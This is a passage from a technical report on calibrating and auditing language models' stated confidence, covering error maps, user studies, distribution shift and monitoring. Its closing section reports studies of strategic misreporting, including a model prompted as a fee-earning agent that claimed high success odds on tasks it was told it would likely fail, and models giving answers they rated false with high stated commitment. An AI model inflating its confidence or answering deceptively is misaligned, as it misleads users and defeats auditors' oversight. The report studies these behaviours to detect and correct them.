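Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A pharmacist who can look up a drug interaction has more to gain from a warning than they did.

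### Teaching people where a model fails

A description of a model's weak regions can help someone decide whether to ask it a question at all, whereas stated confidence arrives only with the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn to tell when an AI will err, varying how simple the pattern of errors was and how much it depended on chance. Both properties affected people's understanding and the accuracy of the human-AI team, and simple, predictable errors were the easiest to work with.

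*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research program on explaining AI, describes an extreme case in which researchers built battle-game AIs that failed under exact conditions, such as an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood the rule could move their own units to draw the enemy away. There is no such rule for drug interactions, because the topic label doesn't show which answers are wrong.

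*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested the whole process, from finding regions to teaching people about them. A program looks for regions where people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model describes each region, then revises the description using examples that the description wrongly covers or misses. In each lesson, a person tries an example, learns the right answer, and then sees the region's description, how accurate people and the AI are there, and more examples.

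The researchers tested these lessons on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering MMLU questions with GPT-3.5. They also tested showing people a recommendation beside each case on whether to use the AI's answer.

| Who decides | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
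| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons improved performance on traffic lights relative to people who had the AI but no lessons or recommendations (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). No other difference from that group was statistically significant, including the drop with recommendations on MMLU (p = 0.10). Every group had seen a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of cases, such as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 90% on those with more than five. Even with this simple map, people using the AI without lessons did no better than people working alone. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons added little on MMLU because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed doubt already.

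Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, identified poor descriptions as another reason for the disappointing MMLU result. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's descriptions matched groups of questions on which models were known to do badly, such as those testing a particular school mathematics skill. The method of Mozannar and colleagues averaged at most 3.25. Simply showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common averaged as much as 4.47.

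The other reason was how success was measured. A person may know that the model is likely to be wrong and still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, before and after reading the descriptions from the earlier study. Eighteen got better at predicting when it would fail. But the study had no comparison group that hadn't read the descriptions, and both rounds used the same questions, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

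The teaching also made participants worse at anticipating failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly fit them. Johnson and colleagues found another problem, which is that people's own descriptions of error groups were often wrong.

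Stringham and colleagues propose two tests of whether a group is worth teaching. Coverage is the group's share of all the model's errors, and the error ratio is its wrong answers divided by its right ones. They require a ratio of at least 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. Drug interactions have a coverage of 75% but a ratio of only 150/350 = 0.43, so they would narrowly fail. Interactions in Spanish would pass, with a ratio of 95/155 = 0.61 and a coverage of 48%. A map of stated confidence suggests a different priority, because users most need a warning where the model's stated confidence is too high to alert them to likely errors.

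### Warnings beside the answer

A program can match questions to descriptions so that people don't have to, and show a warning whenever a description applies. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people, who looked for fake hotel reviews or identified satellite images or birds. A third worked alone, a third saw a mock AI's output, and a third saw both that output and notices such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases, and on 40% and 20% of the cases in two groups where it was weak.

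On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the notices were significantly more accurate than people working alone. They were not on satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate in any task than people with the AI but no notices. The notices helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker, where the AI's mistakes misled people who had the AI but no notices, while people with notices did about as well as people working alone.

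For reviews, the notices did not improve accuracy in either weak group. A review is either genuine or fake, so participants who reversed the AI's answer in the group where it was 20% accurate would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know what to do with the warning. They recommend descriptions that are short, limited to common or serious failures, and clear about how to respond. For example, "Look up every interaction in the formulary" meets that standard better than "70% accurate on interactions".

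### Deciding where to deploy the model

A hospital has to decide in advance which kinds of question staff may ask the model. The map adds the model's accuracy in each region. Without it, the hospital would treat both drug topics alike, because the model states 80% confidence on each.

Whether this changes the decision depends on the accuracy the hospital requires. Subramani and colleagues score a confidence signal at each level of risk. If u is the required chance of being right, each right answer shown earns 1 − u points and each wrong answer withheld earns u. Dividing the total by what a perfect signal would earn gives a score between 0 and 1. These are the scores for the drug questions.

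| Required chance of being right | Stated confidence | Map by topic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 (allow both topics) | 0.80 (allow both) |
| 75% | 0.57 (allow both) | 0.64 (allow names only) |
| 85% | 0.59 (allow neither) | 0.67 (allow names only) |
| 95% | 0.83 (allow neither) | 0.83 (allow neither) |

The map makes a difference only when the required accuracy lies between 70% and 90%, the accuracies on the two topics. The hospital could skip making one for a low-risk or very high-risk use. The hospital also has to allow for sampling error. The upper bound of about 12.5% on the error rate for drug names is low enough to approve a use that requires 85% accuracy but not one that requires 90%.

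The gap between stated confidence and accuracy matters when staff see and act on the stated confidence. A pharmacist who looks up any answer with a stated confidence below 75% will check the veterinary answers, most of which are wrong. She will act on the interaction answers without checking them, because their stated confidence is at least 75%, even though fewer than 75% are correct.

### Relaxing where the map shows no problem

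A map could also make people careless in the regions it marks as reliable. The drug names still contain 50 errors. Suppose the pharmacist had been catching 40% of these in her ordinary work, but stops looking because the map shows 90% accuracy. She then misses 20 errors she would have caught, which offsets the 20 extra errors the map helped her find in review.

The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues suggests that notices about an AI's known weak regions could lead people to rely on it too much in undiscovered ones. They report that the notices' most consistent effect was to make people rely more on the AI in cases without a notice. This helped because the mock AI was right on 95% of those cases. If those cases had included an undiscovered weak region, the same reliance would have reduced people's accuracy there.

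An overseer can test reviewers for carelessness by mixing known errors into the regions marked as reliable and counting how many they catch. Users' behavior may also offer clues. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links five behavior patterns to overreliance, a first step towards detecting it while people work.

A manager could also misuse the map by stopping all checks in a region because its average gap is small. Even in a region with no gap between stated confidence and accuracy, the error rate may be too high for some uses.

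### Disagreement between models

Other signals may find errors better than a map does. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a project led from MIT, address the case in which a model repeats the same wrong answer every time. Their method compares its answers with those of other models:

own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

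total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

If a model always gives the same answer, its own uncertainty is 0. If that answer's average similarity to other models' answers is 0.3, the model's total uncertainty is 0.7, all of it from disagreement between models.

On SimpleQA, a wrong answer from GPT-4o had a 59% chance of getting a higher uncertainty than a right one when only the model's own uncertainty was used, and a 70% chance when total uncertainty was used. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chance rose only from 53% to 58%. In the main tests, on five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, total uncertainty did better on average on all ten tasks. It used the same number of samples, with two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one.

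The method works best when a question has one correct answer. Models can phrase a good summary in many ways, and these differences look like uncertainty. A model that gives a correct answer the others miss will also look unreliable.

Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, either. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those (71%), compared with the 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter when wrong. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were similar, but for Claude Opus 4.7 the excess was not statistically significant. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make these shared errors look more common than they are.

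None of the eleven signals that Hamidieh and colleagues used for comparison was a map of regions, so it is unclear whether a map or disagreement between models would find more errors. Measuring disagreement requires running several models on every new question, while a map requires many marked answers in advance and almost no work afterwards.

An overseer can also combine the map with disagreement between models. Suppose that other models disagree with the invented model on 200 of the 500 interaction questions, and that these include 100 of its 150 errors. Checking those 200 answers finds 100 errors, instead of the 60 expected from checking 200 at random. But the 300 answers on which the models agree still contain 50 errors, an error rate of 17%. The pharmacist can see from the map that agreement on interactions deserves less trust than agreement on drug names.

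### What else the marked answers could buy

A developer might do better to use the marked answers to improve the model. If a reviewer checks 200 of every 1,000 answers, choosing them with the topic map catches 20 more errors than choosing them at random. Training that raised accuracy from 80% to 82% would prevent as many errors without a reviewer.

Cabrera and colleagues report that developers don't fix every known weakness because the right training data may be scarce or expensive, and fixing one problem can cause others. Many organizations that use a commercial model can't retrain it at all, so their realistic options are to add reviewers or switch models. Routine reviews also produce marked answers, so part of the cost of a map may already be budgeted. A developer who trains on these answers needs new ones to measure the gaps afterwards.

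### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed people where a model's stated confidence is too high or too low. Steyvers and colleagues matched wording to other confidence measures, and the teaching studies described regions where errors occur. Most participants were crowd workers without expert knowledge, and the language models were from 2024 or earlier. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that overreliance on chatbots is hard to measure because an answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

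A direct test would give two groups of pharmacists the same answers with the same stated confidence, and also show one group the confidence corrected by region. The researchers would count the errors each group caught, separately for drug interactions and drug names. The counts for names would show whether the map makes people careless. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 40% to 20%, the test would need about 80 name errors per group. At the natural error rate of 10%, each group would have to review about 800 answers about names, and somewhat more because one careless reviewer can miss many errors.

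## When the inputs or the model change

A miscalibration map describes one model answering one collection of questions at one time. After an auditor finishes it, users may turn to other topics, the right answers may change, or the provider may replace the model. Some of these changes leave the map correct, while others turn overconfidence into underconfidence or the reverse.

### Four changes and the drug questions

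The mildest change is a new mix of regions that the map already covers. As in the earlier drug example, this changes the overall gap even if the model stays the same. If interactions rise from 50% to 90% of the questions, overall accuracy falls to 72% and the gap goes from 0 to +8 points. The map is still right, because the corrected confidences of 70% for interactions and 90% for names now also average 72%. But a system that shows only the name answers now answers a tenth of the questions instead of half.

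A change in the right answers does more damage. Suppose regulators rename many drugs and the model keeps giving the old names, so its accuracy on names drops to 60%. On the map, the model is underconfident about names by 10 points, but it is now overconfident by 20. Following the map and raising its confidence from 80% to 90% widens the gap to 30 points. The earlier rule, which shows answers with a corrected confidence of at least 85%, now selects the less accurate topic. Of 1,000 questions split evenly between the topics, it shows the 500 name answers, 200 of which are wrong, and withholds the 500 interaction answers, 150 of which are wrong.

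Users may also ask questions unlike any in the sample, such as questions about children's doses after a hospital opens a new ward. The auditor has no measurements for such questions, but software built on the map may return a number anyway. In a miscalibration field, for example, if 1,000 marked questions all lie 3σ from the new one, their weights add up to only 0.12, but the formula still produces a gap of ordinary size. A decision tree also returns a number, because it puts every question into some leaf.

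Finally, a new version of the model can differ from the old one in confidence, accuracy or both. Suppose the new version states 90% on every drug question but is no more accurate. An auditor who stored only the old gaps between confidence and accuracy would subtract 10 points on interactions and get 80%, which is still 10 points too high. If she had stored the accuracies, she could keep using 70% and 90% until the model's accuracy changed.

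| Situation | Overall accuracy | Overall gap | Gap on interactions | Gap on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the auditor made the map | 80% | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| 90% of questions concern interactions | 72% | +8 | +10 | −10 |
| Accuracy on names falls to 60% | 65% | +15 | +10 | +20 |
| A new version states 90% throughout | 80% | +10 | +20 | 0 |

Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the model. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, moving an answer from the model's turn to the user's message changed stated confidence by an average of 18 percentage points.

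Marks can also go out of date during training. Yang and colleagues trained models on marks that recorded which questions the original model could solve. When they trained Qwen3-4B on the labels alone, its decisions on science questions matched those marks more and more closely, while its ability to solve those questions declined. They therefore retested each trained model before scoring its decisions.

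### When calibration carries over to new users

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, worked out when predictions fitted to one population remain unbiased in another. Give each question a weight equal to its share among the new users divided by its share among the old ones. If the chance of a right answer to each question has not changed, then

average gap among new users = average over old answers of weight × (confidence − mark).

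When interaction questions rise from 50% to 90% of the total, each interaction question has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each name question a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Before correction, the formula gives 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 8 points, as above. After the topic correction, both regions have a gap of zero, so the formula gives zero for any weights that depend only on topic, and the auditor doesn't need to know the new mix in advance.

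The map fails if the mix of questions changes in a way that the map doesn't track. Suppose each topic keeps its share of the questions, but 90% of the interaction questions are now in Spanish. The model answers 62% of those correctly, compared with 78% of the English ones, so its accuracy on interactions falls to 63.6%. A map by topic still corrects the model's confidence to 70%, which is 6.4 points too high.

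Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this for predictions that are unbiased over a chosen class of weights. The error in the new population is at most the error of a method that reweights the data for that population, plus the calibration tolerance and a term for how badly the chosen weights describe the change. Their main theorem covers only the average over the whole new population, where errors in different regions can cancel.

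For calibration within regions to carry over, the original predictions must also be calibrated on combinations of the regions with the possible changes in mix, as Ye and Li (2026) show in *Multicalibration Boosting*. In the earlier example, correcting by topic and then by language left a gap of +1.5 points on Spanish interactions and −1.5 on Spanish names, with the opposite signs in English. If 90% of the questions in each topic become Spanish, the overall gap is still zero, but the model is now overconfident by 1.2 points on interactions and underconfident by 1.2 on names.

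The guarantee is again weaker for small regions. Under Ye and Li's bound, a tolerance of 0.2 points allows an error of 10 points if all the new questions fall in a region that held 2% of the original sample.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys by using one to predict what share of people in the other would die within 15 years. The death rates were 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, so using the first survey's rate as the prediction for the second gave an error of about 10 percentage points. A standard prediction model reduced the error to 1.1 points, and correcting that model for multicalibration reduced it to 0.5. The correction reduced the error from 6.0 points to 1.8 among people aged 18 to 24, but raised the error from 0.5 to 2.2 among those over 75.

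A second test, on voting, used larger and larger differences between the populations. A correction built from decision trees worked well when the difference also followed a decision tree, but had considerable errors when it followed a smooth formula. An auditor therefore can't assume that a map with many regions will work for whatever change comes next.

All of this assumes that the chance of a right answer to each question stays the same, but data from real studies often contradict that assumption. *Beyond reweighting* examined four hypotheses that researchers had tested on 13 panels of participants. The results varied between panels, and differences in the participants' recorded characteristics were not enough to explain the variation.

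*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to changes in the right answers, by letting the weights depend on the answer as well as the question. But the weights have to include every change the guarantee covers, so the auditor must foresee each one. Also, a single confidence level for questions about drug names can't be calibrated both before the renaming, when the model is 90% accurate, and after it, when the model is 60% accurate.

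### Inferring the mix from 20 questions

If a map covers the regions, a new user's first few questions can help predict which of them the user will ask about. Li and colleagues built their few-shot recalibrator on this idea in 2024. It takes 20 questions without their answers and predicts how accurate the model will be above each confidence threshold.

The researchers made the training data by mixing subjects at random, such as 80% biology and 20% history. The answers were already marked, so they could calculate the true accuracy curve for each of 20,000 mixtures. They trained a small language model, LLaMA-7B, to take a sample of the questions and predict the curve at ten thresholds. The training penalized overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate lets more wrong answers through.

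Unmarked questions can be enough, as the drug example shows. If 90% of a user's questions concern interactions, the share in a sample of 20 has a standard error of about 7 points. Because the two topics differ in accuracy by 20 points, the resulting estimate of overall accuracy has a standard error of only about 1.3 points. Marking the same 20 answers and ignoring the map would give a standard error of 10 points.

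Li and colleagues got results consistent with this when they tested Google's PaLM 2 on new mixtures of MMLU subjects. They wanted to find a threshold above which at least 90% of answers were right.

| Source of the threshold | Mixtures that met the goal | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One curve for all subjects | 64% | 0.082 |
| 20 marked answers from the mixture | 47% | 0.078 |
| Recalibrator, 20 unmarked questions | 85% | 0.053 |

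The uncorrected model had a calibration error of 0.063, so the first two methods made calibration worse. The recalibrator still succeeded on 81% of mixtures when it was given only five questions. Its thresholds were also stricter, so it retained fewer answers than the single curve did.

On ten sets of XNLI questions left out of training, the recalibrator met the same goal in 74% of mixtures, compared with 63% for a single curve. Each set paired a genre, such as speeches, with one of 15 languages. Most of those genres and languages probably appeared in training in other pairings, so this is a fairly easy test of unfamiliar inputs.

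These experiments used token probabilities on tasks with fixed options, and the models are now old. A recalibrator of this kind also takes only questions as input, so it will predict the same curve as before if the right answers change or a new version replaces the model. Using newer models would not remove this limitation.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration under shift

Kamath, Jia and Liang found in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) that question-answering models were overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question. A separate error predictor was better than the models' own confidence for deciding which answers to withhold. It improved when its training data included some unfamiliar questions, even if these were of a different kind from those in the test.

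*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort a customer's message. Confidence is again the token probability, rescaled over the options. The paper tests Qwen3-4B on familiar tasks and several changed ones, before and after recalibrating it by fine-tuning and temperature scaling on the familiar tasks.

| Task | Accuracy before | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
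|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 91% | 0.084 | 0.038 |
| A near-duplicate option added | 90% | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| Half the requests fit no listed category | 87% | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| MMLU | 71% | 0.260 | 0.077 |
| Financial posts, 20 topics | 60% | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Banking requests, 77 types | 55% | 0.400 | 0.128 |

Calibration worsened along with accuracy because confidence barely changed on the new tasks. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence fell only from over 99% on familiar tasks to about 95% on banking requests, while accuracy fell by 36 points. Recalibration reduced the calibration error on every task, but the error on banking requests was still more than three times the error on familiar tasks.

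The small changes in the table give weaker evidence about whether accuracy or calibration fails first. Adding a near-duplicate option lowered the recalibrated model's accuracy by about two points and doubled its calibration error. But that test had 204 questions, against 1,200 for the familiar tasks, and small samples inflate the measured calibration error.

Ranking held up better. On average across the changed tasks, the recalibrated Qwen3-4B's scores separated right decisions from wrong ones about 80% of the time, and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B's did so about 75% of the time. But on the banking and financial tasks, even among the 5% of decisions the smaller model was most confident about, 30% to 60% were wrong.

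A threshold certified on old data gives limited protection. Saeed and colleagues set thresholds meant to keep errors among answered questions below 10%, then tested them on nine changed tasks across three training runs. With a threshold on the highest option probability, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 5 of 27 for the larger. With a learned risk score, it did so in 5 and 3 tests, respectively. Besides the highest option probability, the score used the margin between the top two options and the number of options. Its training data included two extra tasks that differed from both the familiar tasks and the test tasks. These results agree with those of Kamath and colleagues.

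The risk score became less reliable when it included an input's distance from familiar inputs. Distance alone separated right from wrong decisions barely better than chance, because some unfamiliar tasks were easy and some familiar-looking questions were hard. An auditor can use distance to find where she lacks data, but not to determine whether the model is overconfident there.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) found a similar order of failure outside language models. It tested 12 methods that predict a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, using seven datasets on subjects including concrete, engines and air sensors. It compared the methods on ordinary test data, on mildly shifted data that still overlapped the training data, and on severely shifted data, such as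 heat beyond anything in the training data.

The ranges from an ensemble of five neural networks contained the true value in 96% of ordinary cases and 91% under the mild shift, but only 81% in the worst subgroup under that shift. Under the severe shift, the overall figure fell to 60%. Wider ranges still tended to go with larger errors, with a median correlation of 0.65, so the widths still partly ranked the predictions by error after calibration had failed. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling the ranges with data from the new conditions could restore calibration.

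Methods based on decision trees failed in a way that rescaling can't fix. In one dataset, buildings with more glass need more heating. Trees trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing predicted the same heating load at 40% as at 25%, and their predicted ranges contained the true value at most 4% of the time. An auditor who uses a tree to divide questions into regions should expect the same behavior on questions outside the range of her sample.

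One method gave no range when too little of the old data resembled the new case. Under the severe shift, it gave no range in 85% of cases. Its ranges for the rest were mostly well calibrated, except on concrete, where only 67% of the few it gave contained the true value.

Choosing settings on old data did not solve the problem either. Improvements on held-out training data predicted improvements under the mild shift (rank correlation 0.40) but not under the severe one (0.04). An auditor who picks the correction that worked best on last year's questions can't assume it will also work best on a new kind of question.

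These experiments measured token probabilities or numerical ranges. With stated confidence, calibration and ranking may fail in a different order, particularly if a model gives the same number for every question. Its calibration would then worsen by exactly as much as its accuracy fell, and its stated confidence would not have ranked right answers above wrong ones even before the change.

### Keeping the map current

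An auditor can detect some changes without marking any answers, but not all of them.

| Check | New mix | Unfamiliar questions | Changed right answers | New model or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count questions in each region | Detects | Often misses | Misses | Misses |
| Measure distance to marked questions | Misses | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Rerun a fixed set of questions | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |
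| Mark fresh answers in each region | Map still valid | Detects if sampled | Detects | Detects |

The first two checks complement each other. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 changed ones. Measuring each input's distance from familiar ones detected a new type of task in at least 97% of streams, usually within about a dozen inputs. It detected a new mix of familiar categories in at most 1%, because each input still looked ordinary. Comparing how often the model chose each category in its last 50 decisions with the earlier frequencies detected the new mix in 95% to 99% of streams, after about 36 inputs. It also raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams, above the 5% target.

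Neither check is dependable when inputs look the same but their relation to the right answer has changed. Lawal and colleagues trained methods on readings from an air sensor before December and tested them on the following winter. On any one measurement, at most 1.6% of the new readings fell outside the range of the old ones. Yet for one method, the share of predicted ranges that contained the true value dropped to between 69% and 74% in every month from December to March. The drop came with the season, so a check in November would have given no warning.

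To detect a change of model or prompt, the auditor can rerun a few hundred marked questions every week and after each announced update. She compares the answers and stated confidence with earlier runs, and only has to mark answers that differ. Two runs of the old version show how much variation to expect by chance. She must also keep the marking key up to date, because after the drugs are renamed, a model that gives the old names still scores 90% against the old key. The check also fails if a model recognizes the test questions and behaves differently on them.

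Only newly marked answers give direct evidence of the current gap. Each week the auditor could mark 20 random name answers against a current source and treat 14 or fewer correct as a warning. If accuracy is still 90%, the chance of a warning is about 1%. If it has fallen to 60%, the chance is 87%, so she would usually detect the renaming within a week. If it has fallen only to 80%, the chance is 20%, so she should also add up the marks over several weeks.

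The sample has to include answers the system withholds. Otherwise, an auditor who hides all the interaction answers will never learn that a new version has improved on them. The sample should also draw on many users. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on readings from the same engines the model had trained on, the ranges were too narrow for new engines. Twenty questions from a single conversation could mislead an auditor in the same way. Even a good sample misses opposite changes within a region, such as a gain in English that offsets a loss in Spanish.

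An auditor should decide in advance when to retire a region, which means that the system stops using its gap until she has measured it again. These rules would suit the drug questions:

1. If a weekly sample reaches the limit, mark 100 more answers at once, and retire the region if they confirm the change.
2. If the model, the prompt or the wording of the confidence request changes, retire every region.
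3. If an authority changes the right answers in a region, retire it without waiting for new marks.
4. If a region has had no fresh marks for a set period, such as three months, retire it.

The first rule requires more marks because an unchanged region has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weekly checks. The third rule works only if someone tells the auditor about the change, and the fourth can leave a wrong gap in use for up to three months.

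While a region is retired, the system could refer its questions to a person or apply a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold requires less human work but is less safe. Among streams that switched to MMLU questions, it reduced the share in which more than 10% of answers were wrong from 98% to 44% for Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 100% to 84% for Qwen3-4B. In one other case, it made error rates above 10% more common.

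Restoring a region takes more marked examples than raising an alarm. Saeed and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B on new tasks and used 160 marked examples to set a new threshold for each. On one task, the model could then answer 67% of requests with an error rate of 3.5%. On the financial posts, it answered 7% and got 27% of those wrong, although the target error rate was 10%. An auditor should therefore check a new threshold on a separate sample before relying on it.

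The map also needs to show where there is no data, because a user could read a blank as a gap of zero. Each region's entry can list the gap, its interval, the number of marks, their date and the model version, or say "not measured". For a miscalibration field, the auditor can display a gap only where the weights of nearby marked answers add up to at least 20, the level that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use in training. The children's dose questions, with a total weight of 0.12, would then show as "not measured". This rule still fails to flag questions that are close to marked ones in the embedding but differ in an important detail, such as a single word that changes an adult's dose to a child's.

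## When the confidence report is strategic or tampered with

The corrections described so far assume that nobody gains from a wrong confidence figure. A model that is rewarded when people use it may inflate its confidence, a provider may lower the figure for customers it wants to turn away, and an outsider may alter the input to change the figure. The confidence an auditor measures may then differ from the confidence users get.

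### Overconfidence with and without a motive

A confidence gap doesn't show what caused it. The +10-point gap on drug interactions would look the same whether training had inflated the model's stated confidence or the model had chosen the number to get past a threshold. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call the first case false confidence and the second feigned confidence. They count a misleading output as strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues some objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose the output for that reason.

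How long a correction lasts depends partly on why the stated confidence is wrong. If a model reports 80% out of habit but is right about 70% of the time, subtracting 10 points works until the inputs or the model change. If the model reports 80% to get past a threshold, and can learn that it now needs a higher number to pass, it may start reporting 90%.

Experiments on this subject also differ in how strongly they push the model to mislead. Some tell it to give a false answer, some give it a payoff that a false report would increase, and some only describe a situation in which misleading someone would help. The first two kinds can show that a model is able to mislead, but not how often it does so without such instructions or incentives.

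### A model that earns a fee when people use it

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyze an agent with a stake in being used. Their game has two rounds. With the numbers from their experiments, each round goes as follows:

1. The agent receives a task and learns its true chance of success, which is 85% if the task is easy and 15% if it is hard.
2. It reports one of these two numbers to the user.
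3. The user either does the task herself, which always works but costs her 0.50, or pays the agent 0.10 to try. A completed task is worth 1 to her.
4. She learns whether the agent can do the task only if she uses it.

Doing the task herself leaves the user with 0.50. Using the agent leaves her, on average, with its chance of success minus 0.10, so she should use it only if that chance is above 60%. The agent keeps its fee even if it fails. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones send whichever report should earn them the most in fees. She doesn't know which kind of agent she has, or how often its tasks are easy.

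Honest reporting by all agents is not an equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that neither side could gain by abandoning). Suppose all agents reported honestly and the user knew it. A report of 85% would always mean an easy task, so she would attribute any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report 85%, collect the fee, fail, and keep its reputation. The proof covers the two-round game and excludes equilibria whose final round could be better for both sides.

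How often a strategic agent inflates its confidence depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it claims 85% on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, it claims 85% on every hard task when the first fee matters enough compared with the second, and only on some of them otherwise. An agent can also gain by understating its confidence, because a user who turns it down never sees it fail. Understatement occurs in equilibrium only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

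Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told the model its chance of success on each task, so poor self-assessment couldn't explain a false report. On 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, the model claimed an 85% chance of success. It reported easy tasks truthfully 98% of the time. Other wordings of the question raised the 56% to as much as 86%.

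The model's strategic role came from its prompt, which said that it was "STRATEGIC", that it should maximize its payoff, and that a strategic agent's report need not be true. The prompt did not tell the model to inflate its reported confidence, but few users give a chatbot such a role. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human approval could create a similar motive without anyone intending it, but this experiment doesn't test that.

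A map made under the same incentive would show the inflation. If 80% of tasks are easy, an agent with the measured habits succeeds on 76% of the tasks for which it reports 85% confidence, a gap of +9 points. If only 20% are easy and it inflates at the same rate, it succeeds on 36%, a gap of +49 points. The user in the game sees at most one outcome before she has to decide again, but an auditor can pool outcomes from many users. With about 150 tasks reported at 85%, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting that the agent succeeds on only 76% of them.

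### The same questions with and without the game

A map of the questions on which a model's stated confidence is wrong could itself be badly wrong if it was made without the incentive. In a second experiment, the model judged its own chance of being right on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Arghal and colleagues asked the questions both plainly and inside the game, collecting 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

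| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence gap | +9.6 points | +19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers given at 90% or above | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled, but the doubling is not a clean measure of strategic inflation. Only 3.5 points of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The other 6.1 came from lower accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. A plain prompt padded to the same length did not lower accuracy, but the padding also specified the answer format, so length could still be the cause. Separately, stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the game, 56% of the confidence reports were exactly 100%.

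The last row of the table matters most to an auditor. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% or above averaged about 98% confidence in both conditions. A correction fitted to the plain answers would lower that figure by 11.5 points, but the corrected figure would still be about 12 points too high in the game.

Even a map made inside the game can undo only part of the damage. Arghal and colleagues calculated how much a perfectly rational user would lose at the 56% rate. If she took the reports at face value, she would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the agent misreports, she would recover only 29% of that loss. She couldn't recover the rest because the agent now reports 85% on both easy and hard tasks. Likewise, a map can lower 85% to 76%, but it can't identify the hard tasks unless they share some other visible feature, such as a topic.

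*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests grounding confidence statements in demonstrated performance, which is close to replacing the stated number with the accuracy recorded in a map. It also points to rules from economics that make honest reporting an agent's best choice under certain assumptions. For example, scoring rules such as the Brier score reward a forecaster for honesty if it cares only about its score, but Arghal and colleagues cite work showing that this can fail when the forecaster has an interest in the decision.

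### Belief and commitment in deceptive answers

A model can also give an answer that it rates as false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models for two ratings with each answer. Belief is the model's rating of how likely the answer is to be factually correct, which is what stated confidence usually means. Commitment is its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged.

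When a prompt told three open models to answer falsely, their average belief in those answers was between 5% and 12%. Their commitment was higher and easy to raise. On a set of ethical dilemmas, asking Qwen3-32B to report the highest confidence it could justify raised its commitment from 44% to 85%, while its belief stayed at 5% to 7%.

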